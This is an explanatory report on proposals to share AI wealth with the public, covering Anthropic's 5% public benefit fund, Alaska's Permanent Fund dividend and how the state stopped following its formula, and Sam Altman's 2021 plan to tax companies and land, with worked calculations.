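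Share price may also be the wrong measure if the money is for displaced workers. In June, Anthropic proposed government policies for three levels of disruption, defined by unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Its own fund is not tied to unemployment. If a rival's models displaced the workers, Anthropic's value might fall just as the need for the money grew. If Anthropic prospered while employment stayed steady, the fund would grow anyway, and the board would have to find another use for it.

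### Where "roughly 20%" comes from

Anthropic said that about 20% of its shares would go to public purposes, not counting any later additions to the fund. The fund's 5% is about a quarter of that, and the rest comes from the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity and from a program that matches employees' donations.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the shares each of the seven founders held on September 30, including some stock options. Each held between 241 million and 245 million, for a total of 1.70 billion, or about 10% of the company. If they gave away 80%, that would be 1.36 billion shares.

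Under the matching program, Anthropic gives three shares for each one donated by employees whose offer letters came before May 17, 2024, and one for each share donated by other employees. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of their own shares, or 242 million shares at the $95 price it used.

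| Source of the shares | Shares | Share of 16.9bn | What holds the donor to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 0.80 × 1.70bn = 1,360m | 8.1% | a public promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850m | 5.0% | Anthropic's board |
| Company's match | 550m | 3.3% | a written plan, once the employee donates |
| Employees' own gifts (estimate) | $23bn ÷ $95 = 242m | 1.4% | each employee's pledge |
| Total | about 3,000m | 17.8% | |

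The total is about two points short of 20%. Shares that people had already donated, or pledged after September, might explain some of the difference, and the rest might be because the 20% figure is approximate.

The company's match is the most binding part. The plan commits Anthropic to give matching shares when an employee donates vested stock, meaning stock the employee fully owns. It has done this once, giving about 28 million shares in October to match August's donations. But the company owes nothing until employees donate, and some may change their minds. In return for pledging, employees receive Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, according to Mowshowitz. These shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on the company's money.

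The founders' pledge is the largest part and among the weakest legally. It names no charity that could sue for the shares, and seven people would have to carry it out, possibly over decades.

"Public purposes" also covers very different uses. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Some shares may first go into funds that pay out over time on the donor's recommendation. These gifts could do a lot of good, but little of the money would reach an office worker whose job had disappeared. Of the four parts, Anthropic has linked only the fund to payments for such workers.

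### What Anthropic gains by owning the fund

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity (a 501(c)(3) in US law) so that it could switch between forms of giving. This reason has some merit. A charity has to show that its payments serve a charitable purpose, which is simple for grants to food banks but much harder for cash sent to every worker in an industry, some of whom will be well off. An LLC can pay anyone, and it can invest in a business or abandon a program that isn't working without asking a regulator. If AI displaces workers quickly, being able to act quickly could be valuable.

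The drawback is that the shares have not really left the company. If a firm with 95 shares held by outside investors issues 5 more to a subsidiary it owns, the new shares still belong indirectly to those investors, because they own the firm and the firm owns the subsidiary. Their stake shrinks only when the subsidiary sells the shares or gives them away. Until then, Anthropic has only set the shares aside, and the owner of an LLC can normally change its rules or close it unless the operating agreement gives an outsider a veto.

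Ownership also affects what the public can find out. Outsiders know what the OpenAI Foundation holds because charities must publish tax filings, which an LLC doesn't have to do. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report new share issues to investors, so they should learn if the board adds another 2%. The company won't necessarily have to report who receives the fund's grants or why. Anthropic has promised a public-benefit report, but it will largely choose what to include.

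Someone who expected a payment and never got it would have little basis for a lawsuit. California's attorney general could extract conditions from OpenAI because the assets at stake belonged to a charity, which isn't true here. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations lets stockholders sue if directors fail to weigh the company's public purpose. In a listed company, those suing need to own only about $2 million of stock together. But under the same law, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is supposed to help. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over promised shares than to forecast its profits, but someone outside the company must first have a right to the shares.

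The board is the best safeguard. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its special share carries no financial rights. Directors chosen this way have less reason than most to protect stockholders from a 2% dilution. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he regards the trust as a good governance body that is not focused on AI safety. A board that wanted to bind itself could promise a minimum yearly payout or give the shares to an independent trust. Either would reduce the flexibility Anthropic wanted from the LLC.

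### The critics

Some of the early criticism rested on mistakes. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic had "put 20% of your equity in an LLC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, but the LLC gets 5%. The software investor Vijar Kohli complained that the fund would dilute voting rights and hand influence to whoever ran it, but the fund holds Class N shares, which turn into voting shares only when it sells them. Sacks also said it "remains to be seen" whether the money will serve the public, and Anthropic has not yet published anything that settles this.

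Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, told the Associated Press that Anthropic "is playing games here", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. He has also said the company doesn't have "a chance in hell" of meeting its financial projections. If it misses them, the extra 2% steps may not matter much.

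Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more welcoming. He was glad to see the commitment when, in his view, some billionaires are playing down philanthropy's importance. But he warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed success in business had taught them how to give money away, and he recommended supporting nonprofits that already work well. He found the plan hard to judge because it was "all so abstract". His advice fits the fund's donations better than its possible payments to workers, for which there may be no existing nonprofit of the right size.

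Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, said that announcing the fund before the listing let investors "know what they're buying". This is a fair point in Anthropic's favor, since people who bought at $83 could take both the 5% and the possible steps into account. But they could not have priced the steps precisely without knowing how the board would count them.

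### Musk's promise of SpaceX shares

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI, responded to the announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". The next day he promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027 and called it "the first of many", without explaining how it would work. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) valued the promise at $10.7 billion, based on 73 million children and $146.03 per share.

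Musk's plan settles who gets the shares, and once a child owns one, no board can take it back. But it is about a tenth the size of Anthropic's fund at the December 4 price. The fund's $107 billion would come to about $1,470 for each of the same children, compared with $146 from Musk. He might use Trump Accounts, a new federal savings program for children. The Treasury said in September that it wanted to enroll up to 60 million children automatically. Even if it did, about 13 million would need another way to receive their share.

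## What happened to Alaska's oil dividend formula

Nobody has yet received a dividend from an AI company's fund. Alaska has paid one from its oil fund every year since 1982, and several proposals for public AI funds cite it as their model. For more than thirty years, the state calculated the payment with a formula set by law. The formula is still law, but the state stopped following it in 2016, and residents have since received less than half of what it would have paid.

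### From royalties to the fund

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment sends the fund at least 25% of the state's income from mineral royalties, leases and similar payments. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed it, wanted to save part of the coming oil revenue for future generations and curb wasteful spending.

A royalty is a share of the value of the oil, so the state collects it even from a company that makes a loss. Mineral revenue added $535 million to the fund in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The corporation, which manages the fund, made $10.1 billion that year from investments in shares, bonds, property and private companies, about 19 times as much. A dividend calculated on the fund's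 income therefore depends much more on financial markets than on oil.

The fund has two parts, the principal and the earnings reserve. The principal holds the deposits and the gains on them that the fund has not yet cashed in. The state can invest the principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. Interest, dividends and profits from selling assets go into the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend. In June 2026 the principal stood at $73.8 billion and the reserve at $18.1 billion.

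The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) for violating equal protection. Since then, each year's dividend has been the same for every eligible resident, starting with $1,000 in 1982.

### One year through the formula

Under the formula, the corporation adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of the total. Half of that goes to a dividend account. The state then divides the money in the account by the number of eligible residents. Because 21% of a five-year total is 105% of an average year's income, the dividend account gets 52.5% of average annual income.

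This is the calculation for 2023, using income from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC History Projections* (2023) and the number of recipients from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*:

- Net income, fiscal years 2019 to 2023: 3,305 + 3,106 + 7,962 + 4,544 + 2,491 = $21,408 million
- Income available for distribution: 0.21 × 21,408 = $4,496 million
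- Half for dividends: 0.50 × 4,496 = $2,248 million
- Per person: $2,248 million ÷ 624,354 = $3,600

The state paid $1,312.

The exact formula amount would have been slightly lower, because the law also makes small adjustments. The method appears in *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week*, by a campaigner for full dividends, which puts the 2016 transfer at $1.379 billion, or $2,161 per recipient. The final formula amount that year was $2,052, according to Alaska Watchman (2026), so the adjustments took off about 5%.

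Averaging income over five years kept the dividend fairly steady. Net income rose by 156% in fiscal 2021, from $3.1 billion to $8.0 billion, but the amount due under the formula rose by only 32%. However, the dividend could also stay high when the state was short of money. In 2015, after oil prices had fallen, the formula produced a dividend of $2,072, the largest up to then. Governor Bill Walker warned that year that people might see the figure and wrongly think everything was fine, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017).

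### The veto and the court case

In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, following the formula as usual. In June Walker vetoed part of that amount, reducing it to $695.65 million. Overriding the veto required a three-quarters vote of the legislature, which met in July but did not hold one. Each resident received $1,022.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The law said the corporation "shall transfer" half of the distributable income to the dividend account, and they argued that this should happen automatically, without an appropriation that the governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017).

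The case depended on a clause in Alaska's constitution that stops the state from dedicating revenue to a particular purpose in advance. The constitution's drafters wanted the legislature and governor to weigh all spending against other needs every year. The 1976 amendment exempted royalties going into the fund and directed the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read those words as permission to dedicate the income to dividends. The court held that they only let the legislature put the income somewhere else, such as the earnings reserve. It found no sign in the 1976 debates, the ballot summary or the newspapers that voters had meant to give away control of the income. The dividend must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

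The legislature had voted for the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid a conflict with this clause. The formula had looked automatic for 34 years because nobody had used their power to stop the payment.

### The 2018 law

In 2018 the legislature set a rule for how much to take out of the fund each year. The amount is 5% of the fund's average value at the end of the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For fiscal 2027, the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) averages the balances from 2021 to 2025:

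- Average: (81.5 + 75.9 + 77.6 + 80.0 + 84.7) ÷ 5 = $79.9 billion
- Withdrawal: 0.05 × 79.9 = $4.0 billion

This changed the base from income to market value, which is harder to manipulate by choosing when to sell assets. But the law did not settle how much of the withdrawal should go to dividends. The money goes into the general budget, and the legislature decides each year how to divide it.

Withdrawals under the new rule totaled $26.4 billion by December 2025, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). That is more than the $24.4 billion the state had set aside for dividends in all the years before. Dividends from 2018 to 2025 cost about $8.0 billion, or 30% of the withdrawals. The fund is paying out more than ever, but most of the money now goes to public services.

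### Paid and owed

The formula amounts for 2018 to 2023 come from the same calculation as the 2023 example, before the small adjustments. The 2016 amount is from Alaska Watchman, the 2017 amount is from Alaska Public Media, and the 2024 amount is Keithley's estimate. The last two amounts in the table are the governor's estimates, from KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) and *Operating Budget Significant Highlights*.

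| Year | Paid | Formula | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,052 | 50% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | over $2,300 | 48% |
| 2018 | $1,600 | $2,990 | 54% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | $2,980 | 54% |
| 2020 | $992 | $3,020 | 33% |
| 2021 | $1,114 | $3,940 | 28% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $4,230 | 78% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,600 | 36% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $3,644 | 47% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,900 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650 | 33% |

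Someone who collected every payment received $15,932, while the formula would have paid about $36,300. The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include energy relief, which was $200 in 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The 2026 formula figure is probably too low, because the governor's office estimated it before the fund reported $8.2 billion of net income for the year. Each extra $1 billion of income adds $105 million to the dividend account, or about $170 per person.

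Lawmakers now decide the size of the dividend in the state budget. For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for $2,366 million to pay the full formula dividend. The House voted for $992 million, enough for about $1,500 each, and the Senate cut that to $674 million, or $1,000 each, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The full dividend would have taken 59% of the $4.0 billion withdrawal from the Permanent Fund and used more than $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account, about half of what it held (KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026)). The fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, so a larger dividend competes with schools and health care for money. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be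 $1,000* (2025).

### Effects on work and poverty

The best-known study of the dividend's effect on jobs, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. It found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. One explanation is that residents spent the money locally, which created enough jobs to offset any decline in work. On poverty, Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or about 2% to 3% of the population. These results are weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on. They do suggest that the cuts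 take the largest share of income from poorer families. In an article that Keithley quotes, Berman called the cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". The 2025 shortfall was $2,900 per person, or $11,600 for a family of four, which is 29% of a $40,000 family income but only 6% of a $200,000 one.

### Norway's guideline

Norway also saves its oil money in a fund, but it pays no dividends to individuals. The government instead spends the money through the national budget, on public services and lower taxes. Since 2001 a fiscal guideline has limited withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. On an assumed fund of $2 trillion, 3% is $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 for each of roughly 5.6 million Norwegians.

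Norway's guideline is a political agreement that no court enforces, and it allows larger withdrawals in a bad year, as in the 2020 pandemic. It has lasted partly because Norway has to settle only one claim on the money. Alaska has a rule for the withdrawal and a separate formula for the dividend, which can take more than half of the withdrawal.

Alaska's 5% withdrawal rate is also less cautious than Norway's 3%. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation expects the fund's realized income to average 6.2% a year. The withdrawal takes 5%, and protecting the principal from inflation would take another 2.5%, so the earnings reserve would shrink. In January 2026 the Alaska Legislative Finance Division estimated a 33% chance that the reserve would be too small for a full withdrawal at some point in the next ten years. Strong results since then have probably reduced that risk. But if the reserve ran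 out, the state could not make up the difference from the principal, even with tens of billions of dollars in it.

### The principal was safer than the payment

The constitution stops the legislature from spending the principal but does not require anyone to protect its value from inflation. A statute does, but lawmakers have often not followed it, as with the dividend formula. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026) shows that they transferred nothing for this purpose in seven of the eleven fiscal years from 2016 to 2026. By its count, transfers through fiscal 2027 are $4.6 billion short, even after an extra $4 billion in 2020. The corporation's earlier history records another $4 billion deposit in fiscal 2022, which would reduce the gap to about $0.6 billion. The principal has therefore kept most of its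 protection against inflation, although the timing of the transfers depended on politics.

The dividend had no similar protection. One governor halved it with a veto, and later legislatures kept it low through ordinary budgets, whereas they would have needed voters' approval to spend the principal. If the constitution had protected the dividend too, the state would have needed new taxes or deeper cuts to services when oil revenue fell. Anyone who wants an AI fund to pay people a reliable income faces the same choice. If the constitution protects only the savings, the payment will depend on each year's budget.

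## Sam Altman's 2021 plan to tax companies and land

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, suggested giving people company shares of their own through an American Equity Fund. A later Congress could not easily take back those shares, whereas Alaska's lawmakers could cut the dividend because the money passed through the state budget every year. Altman expected AI to shift income from workers to the owners of companies and land, and he wanted the government to tax companies and land instead of wages.

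### The two taxes

Companies above a certain valuation would owe 2.5% of their market value every year. They would pay in shares, most easily by issuing new ones. Private landowners would owe 2.5% of their land's value every year in cash. The fund would divide the shares and cash among all citizens over 18, who could use them as they liked but could not sell or borrow against future payments. Altman did not name the valuation at which the company tax would start, or say whether the public's shares would carry voting rights.

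Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. He also hoped that people who owned shares would want the country's companies to do well.

Altman suggested starting with small payments and reaching the full 2.5% only when GDP had grown by 50% since the law passed. He wrote that the economy had taken 13 years to grow by 50% to its 2019 level. That is roughly true of GDP in current dollars, so inflation would count toward the trigger. The full rate would take effect after about ten years if GDP grew by 4% a year, or after about four years if it grew by 10%. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) reports US nonfinancial debt of $84.1 trillion, or 2.59 times GDP, in mid-2026. GDP was therefore about $32.5 trillion, a little over 40% more than in early 2021, and a law passed in 2021 would now be close to the full rate.

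### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. His inputs give almost exactly that:

- Companies: $50 trillion, doubling in ten years to $100 trillion
- Land without its buildings: $30 trillion, doubling to $60 trillion
- Value left after the taxes push prices down by 15%: 0.85 × 160 = $136 trillion
- Tax: 0.025 × 136 = $3.4 trillion a year
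- Per adult: $3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million = $13,600

Only $5,100 of this would be cash from the land tax. The other $8,500 would be shares, so anyone who needed the money for rent would have to sell them.

American listed companies were worth $78.7 trillion on September 30, 2026, according to Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026). Land is harder to value because most figures count a house and its plot together. The Federal Reserve valued owner-occupied homes at $49.8 trillion in June 2026, 19% more than at the end of 2022. Applying the same increase to Altman's $30 trillion estimate for land gives about $36 trillion, the figure used in the next table. This is probably too low, since it leaves out any gains in 2021 and 2022. The table also uses Altman's assumptions of 250 million adults and a 15% fall in prices.

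| | Altman's estimate for 2031 | Full rate on 2026 values | Full rate in 2036 if values double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $100tn | $78.7tn | $157.4tn |
| Land | $60tn | $36tn (assumed) | $72tn |
| Total after a 15% fall | $136tn | $97.5tn | $195tn |
| Tax at 2.5% | $3.4tn | $2.44tn | $4.87tn |
| Per adult | $13,600 | $9,750 | $19,500 |

At 2026 values, each adult would get about $6,690 in shares and $3,060 in cash. An additional $10 trillion in land value would add $850 per adult. Taxing unlisted companies too would add about $1,100 per adult, based on the $91.9 trillion that the Federal Reserve's *All Domestic Sectors; Corporate Equities; Liability, Market Value Levels* (2026) gives for all domestic companies in March.

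Altman's forecast for the total market value of companies has held up well so far. Steady growth from $50 trillion to $100 trillion would have put the total at $71 trillion in March 2026. Siblis Research records $69.0 trillion at the end of 2025 and $75.3 trillion in June 2026.

### Payments that run ahead of profits

A tax on market value raises money before profits arrive. Larch, the invented AI company, would owe $25 billion in shares in year 1, more than its $20 billion operating profit. In year 6 it would owe 2.5% of its $2,250 billion market value, or about $56 billion, which is 37.5% of its $150 billion profit. Anthropic would owe about $41.5 billion a year at its December 4 market value, and nothing under the Windfall Clause.

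The same 2.5% rate can therefore raise very different shares of GDP. Peck (2026), in *The Buffett indicator is flashing a massive warning*, calculates that listed US shares were worth 65.5% of GDP in early 2009 and a record 238.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Assuming share prices did not fall, the company tax would have raised 1.6% of GDP in 2009 and 6.0% in 2026. Corporate profits are also at a record 13% of GDP, so the 2026 tax would equal about 46% of them (6.0 ÷ 13). This comparison is rough because the profits include those of unlisted companies.

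If investors are right about AI, the public would be paid before most of the job losses that the money is meant to offset. If they are wrong, payments would rise and then fall with share prices. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that AI-related companies made up almost half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, just before the market fell in November 2026. He doubts that profits will justify those prices, though he is less sure of this than he was about the housing bubble.

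### A public holding of 22% after ten years

If each company issued enough new shares every year to give the public 2.5% of the enlarged total, and the public kept them all, its stake from these shares would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22.4% of each company after ten years. It would be 39.7% after twenty years and more than half after 28. The formula uses 0.975 because each year's new shares reduce every earlier holding, including the public's, to 97.5% of its previous percentage. If "2.5%" means 2.5% of the shares that already exist, the ten-year figure is 21.9%.

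People would sell some of their shares. If they sold half of each year's shares immediately and kept the rest, their combined holding would be about 11% after ten years. The sellers would probably be the poorest people, who need cash most, so ownership would shift back toward richer people.

### The case for taxing land

Most taxes discourage whatever is taxed. If a government taxes buildings, people build less, but a tax on land cannot reduce the amount of land. It should not raise rents either, because the supply of land stays the same and landlords already charge as much as tenants will pay. Owners also cannot move their land to a country with lower taxes. The American writer Henry George made the case for such a tax in the late 1800s. He also argued, as Altman does, that the tax is fair because a site's value comes mostly from the transport, businesses and neighbors around it, which the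 owner did not create.

If AI makes people richer while land stays scarce, they may bid up land prices, so landowners could gain from AI without doing anything. A land tax would capture some of that gain, which a tax on AI companies would miss.

The tax falls almost entirely on whoever owns the land when the government announces it. Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 4% return, so it sells for $250,000. With a 2.5% tax, buyers need a 6.5% return before tax, and the price drops to about $153,800 ($10,000 ÷ 0.065). A later buyer pays the tax but also pays less for the plot. A 2007 reform in Denmark changed local land tax rates by different amounts, and in 2018 the Danish economists Høj, Jørgensen and Schou reported that land prices had adjusted by roughly the full value of the change.

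Evidence that land taxes encourage building is weaker. In 1979 and 1980, Pittsburgh raised its tax rate on land to more than five times its rate on buildings. In a 1997 study, Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that building activity then rose by about 70% compared with the previous two decades, while it fell in most similar cities in the region. They thought a shortage of office space was the main cause of the increase. The land tax helped mostly by sparing the city from raising other taxes that would have discouraged construction.

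The income from land also limits how much a land tax could raise. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites an objection by Trammell and Patel that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5% of all income, a share that has changed little over time. Five percent of a $32.5 trillion economy is about $1.6 trillion a year. On the 2026 values above, Altman's land tax would raise 0.025 × 0.85 × 36 = $0.77 trillion, nearly half of that amount. Land could pay for a large dividend only if AI considerably increased its share of income.

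The land tax would also require valuing every plot without its buildings. Altman suggested federal assessors, or local assessments that the government would revise across a whole area if sale prices differed too much from them. If that proved too difficult, he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. That would be easier to run but would lose much of the advantage of taxing something in fixed supply. Pittsburgh abandoned its two-rate tax in 2001, after a reassessment caused land tax bills to jump.

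### Falling share prices

Altman expected the taxes to cut the value of companies and land by 15%, and thought that value would recover in only a few years. The 15% estimate looks too small. A 2.5% annual levy shrinks each share's claim on the company by 2.5% a year. If companies pay owners 3% of their value annually through dividends and share buybacks, and investors insist on the same return as before, the shares must yield 5.5% to offset the levy. Their price then falls to 3 ÷ 5.5, or about 55%, of its old level, a drop of 45%. For the drop to be only 15%, companies would have to pay out about 14% of their value a year, which is far more than they do.

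Using a 45% fall for companies and the 38% fall from the land example, the payment on 2026 values drops from $9,750 per adult to about $6,500:

- Companies: 0.55 × 78.7 = $43 trillion
- Land: 0.62 × 36 = $22 trillion
- Per adult: 0.025 × 65 ÷ 250 million = $6,500

Share prices might fall less if investors accepted lower returns, but they could buy foreign shares instead. Phasing in the tax would reduce the fall a little by delaying the larger payments. It could not prevent a fall, because people buying shares consider payments due years ahead.

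The drop in price would mostly transfer wealth from current shareholders to the public, and the Federal Reserve notes that higher-income households own most of the shares. However, a retiree with $400,000 in shares could lose $180,000 on paper and would receive $6,500 a year in return, so making up the loss would take nearly 28 years.

Altman was more worried that companies would return money to shareholders instead of investing it. A dollar kept in a company adds to its market value and is taxed at 2.5% every year. A dollar paid out as a dividend escapes the tax unless the shareholder buys shares in another taxed company. He therefore wanted the rate to stay well below companies' average growth. The US stock market's total value has grown by about 6.6% a year since 1998, partly because new companies have listed, so a 2.5% tax would take more than a third of that growth.

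### Companies that stay private or leave

A tax on listed companies alone would give companies a reason not to list. Altman therefore proposed letting private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue build up their tax in shares for a limited number of years, until they listed. A company that listed after five years would then hand over 1 − 0.975⁵ = 11.9% of its shares. This works well for companies that list, but he suggested that those that stay private pay in cash, which could be impossible. At its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would owe $31 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $40 billion at its third-quarter pace. The gap between public and private companies also matters for the whole economy, since closely held companies made up 18% of the value of US nonfinancial corporations in September 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

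To stop companies from moving their headquarters abroad, Altman proposed a test based on the percentage of revenue they earn in America. Customers are much harder to move than a legal address. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a similar result for taxes on AI services. In its simulations, companies could avoid a tax tied to server location by moving their servers, but this did not reduce a tax on the value that customers received. Making a foreign company issue shares to Americans would be harder, because the law of its own country governs its shares. Congress might have to charge it cash for access to American customers instead.

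### Values that swing

Share prices can fall sharply within days. US stocks lost $3 trillion in value on November 5, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). By November 20 the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October peak (The New Indian Express, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*). If a tax used prices from a single day, any fall in those prices would cut payments by the same percentage.

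Paying in shares solves this problem for the companies. A company that must issue 2.5% of its shares gives up the same proportion of itself whether the share price is high or low. Its value matters only in deciding whether it is large enough to owe the tax.

The fund could make payments steadier for people who rely on them by basing them on average values over several years, as Alaska's does. US stocks fell by 42% in 2008, but their average value over the five years to 2008 was only 3% below the average for the five years to 2007. To do this, the fund would have to hold back some shares in good years. People would then own fewer shares themselves, and the government would control a reserve that a later Congress could spend on something else.

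### Landowners with little cash

Owners would have to pay the land tax in cash even if their land earned nothing. For example, a retired homeowner whose plot was worth $300,000 before the tax would owe $6,375 a year (2.5% of $255,000) if its value fell by 15%, as Altman assumes. On 2026 values, the fund would give her $9,750 a year, which is more than her tax, but only $3,060 of it would be cash. She would have to sell about half of her new shares to pay the rest. A single adult whose plot had been worth more than about $460,000 would owe more in tax each year than the fund gave them.

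Farmers would face a much larger bill. On 1,000 acres originally worth an assumed $8 million, the tax would be $170,000 a year. If the land rented for 3% of its original value, or $240,000, the tax would take 71% of the rent. The government could let such owners postpone the tax until they sold the land or died, as many states do with property tax for older homeowners. After ten years, though, the unpaid tax would equal a quarter of the land's value, even without interest.

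### Apportionment and *Moore v. United States*

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, a rule called apportionment. The Supreme Court has long treated taxes on land as direct. The Sixteenth Amendment exempted income taxes from this rule in 1913, but not taxes on property.

Apportionment would make the rate of a national land tax vary widely between states. Suppose two states have equal populations, but private land is worth $200,000 per person in one and $50,000 in the other. A 2.5% tax would raise $5,000 per person in the first and $1,250 in the second, an average of $3,125. Under apportionment, both states would owe $3,125 per person, so the rate would be 1.6% in the first state and 6.25% in the second. Congress apportioned land taxes in 1798, during the War of 1812 and in 1861, but those taxes were far smaller.

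The case of Charles and Kathleen Moore tested the limits of Congress's power to tax without apportionment. The couple had invested $40,000 in an Indian farm-tool company and owned about 13% of it. A 2017 law taxed them nearly $15,000 on their share of the profits the company had kept since 2006, although they had received no dividends. The Moores argued that they had received no income, so the tax was an unapportioned direct tax on property.

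In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against them. It held that the company had received income and that Congress could tax the shareholders on it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion left open whether Congress could tax wealth or gains on unsold assets. Four justices, in a concurrence and a dissent, wrote that income must be realized, meaning that someone must receive it, so they would likely vote against a tax on unsold gains.

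*Moore* does little to help the land tax, which is a direct tax on any of the justices' readings. The company tax has a better chance of being upheld, because Congress could levy it on the company as a charge for doing business as a corporation. In 1911 the Court upheld such a tax, measured by profits, in *Flint v. Stone Tracy*. A 1916 law based the charge on the value of a corporation's stock instead, at $0.50 per $1,000, or 0.05%. Altman's 2.5% rate is fifty times higher, and opponents would argue that a charge that high is really a tax on property.

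Altman's essay does not mention apportionment. He proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. The same amendment could also exempt the land tax from apportionment, but it would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. State governments could tax land without an amendment, though a state with valuable land would have little reason to share the proceeds with the others.

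### What Altman has proposed since

Altman was first interested in cash payments. He helped fund a study that paid people $1,000 a month for three years, and the recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group. In 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute" on the *All-In* podcast. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or donate, for example to cancer research.

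Altman told the podcaster Theo Von in 2025 that he had lost some of his enthusiasm for basic income and wanted people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which he called "universal basic wealth" (Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake* describes OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund, which would use donated shares instead of a tax. Senator Sanders has backed a similar idea. Altman has also returned to compute, and now suggests free access to computing power in place of money, according to *Lidé kvůli AI pracovat nepřestanou, naopak budou ještě víc zaneprázdněni* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

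A compute allowance would be worth much less than the American Equity Fund at today's prices. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $108 billion of services a year at their third-quarter pace (68 + 40). If they gave all of it to American adults, each person would get $432 worth. The allowance would become more useful as models improved, but competition could lower its resale price. People who had lost their jobs would need that price to stay high enough, because they would have to sell their compute to cover expenses like rent.

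## Public stakes in AI companies: the 5 percent and 50 percent proposals

Altman's 2021 plan would have taken a portion of every large company every year. Two proposals from 2026 would instead transfer shares once to a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. OpenAI suggested that leading AI companies give up 5% of their shares voluntarily. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take 50%.

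### OpenAI's 5% idea

The idea appeared in April in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas that had drawn more than 400 responses by June. It called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes the familiar argument for the fund, that AI will move income from wage earners to owners.

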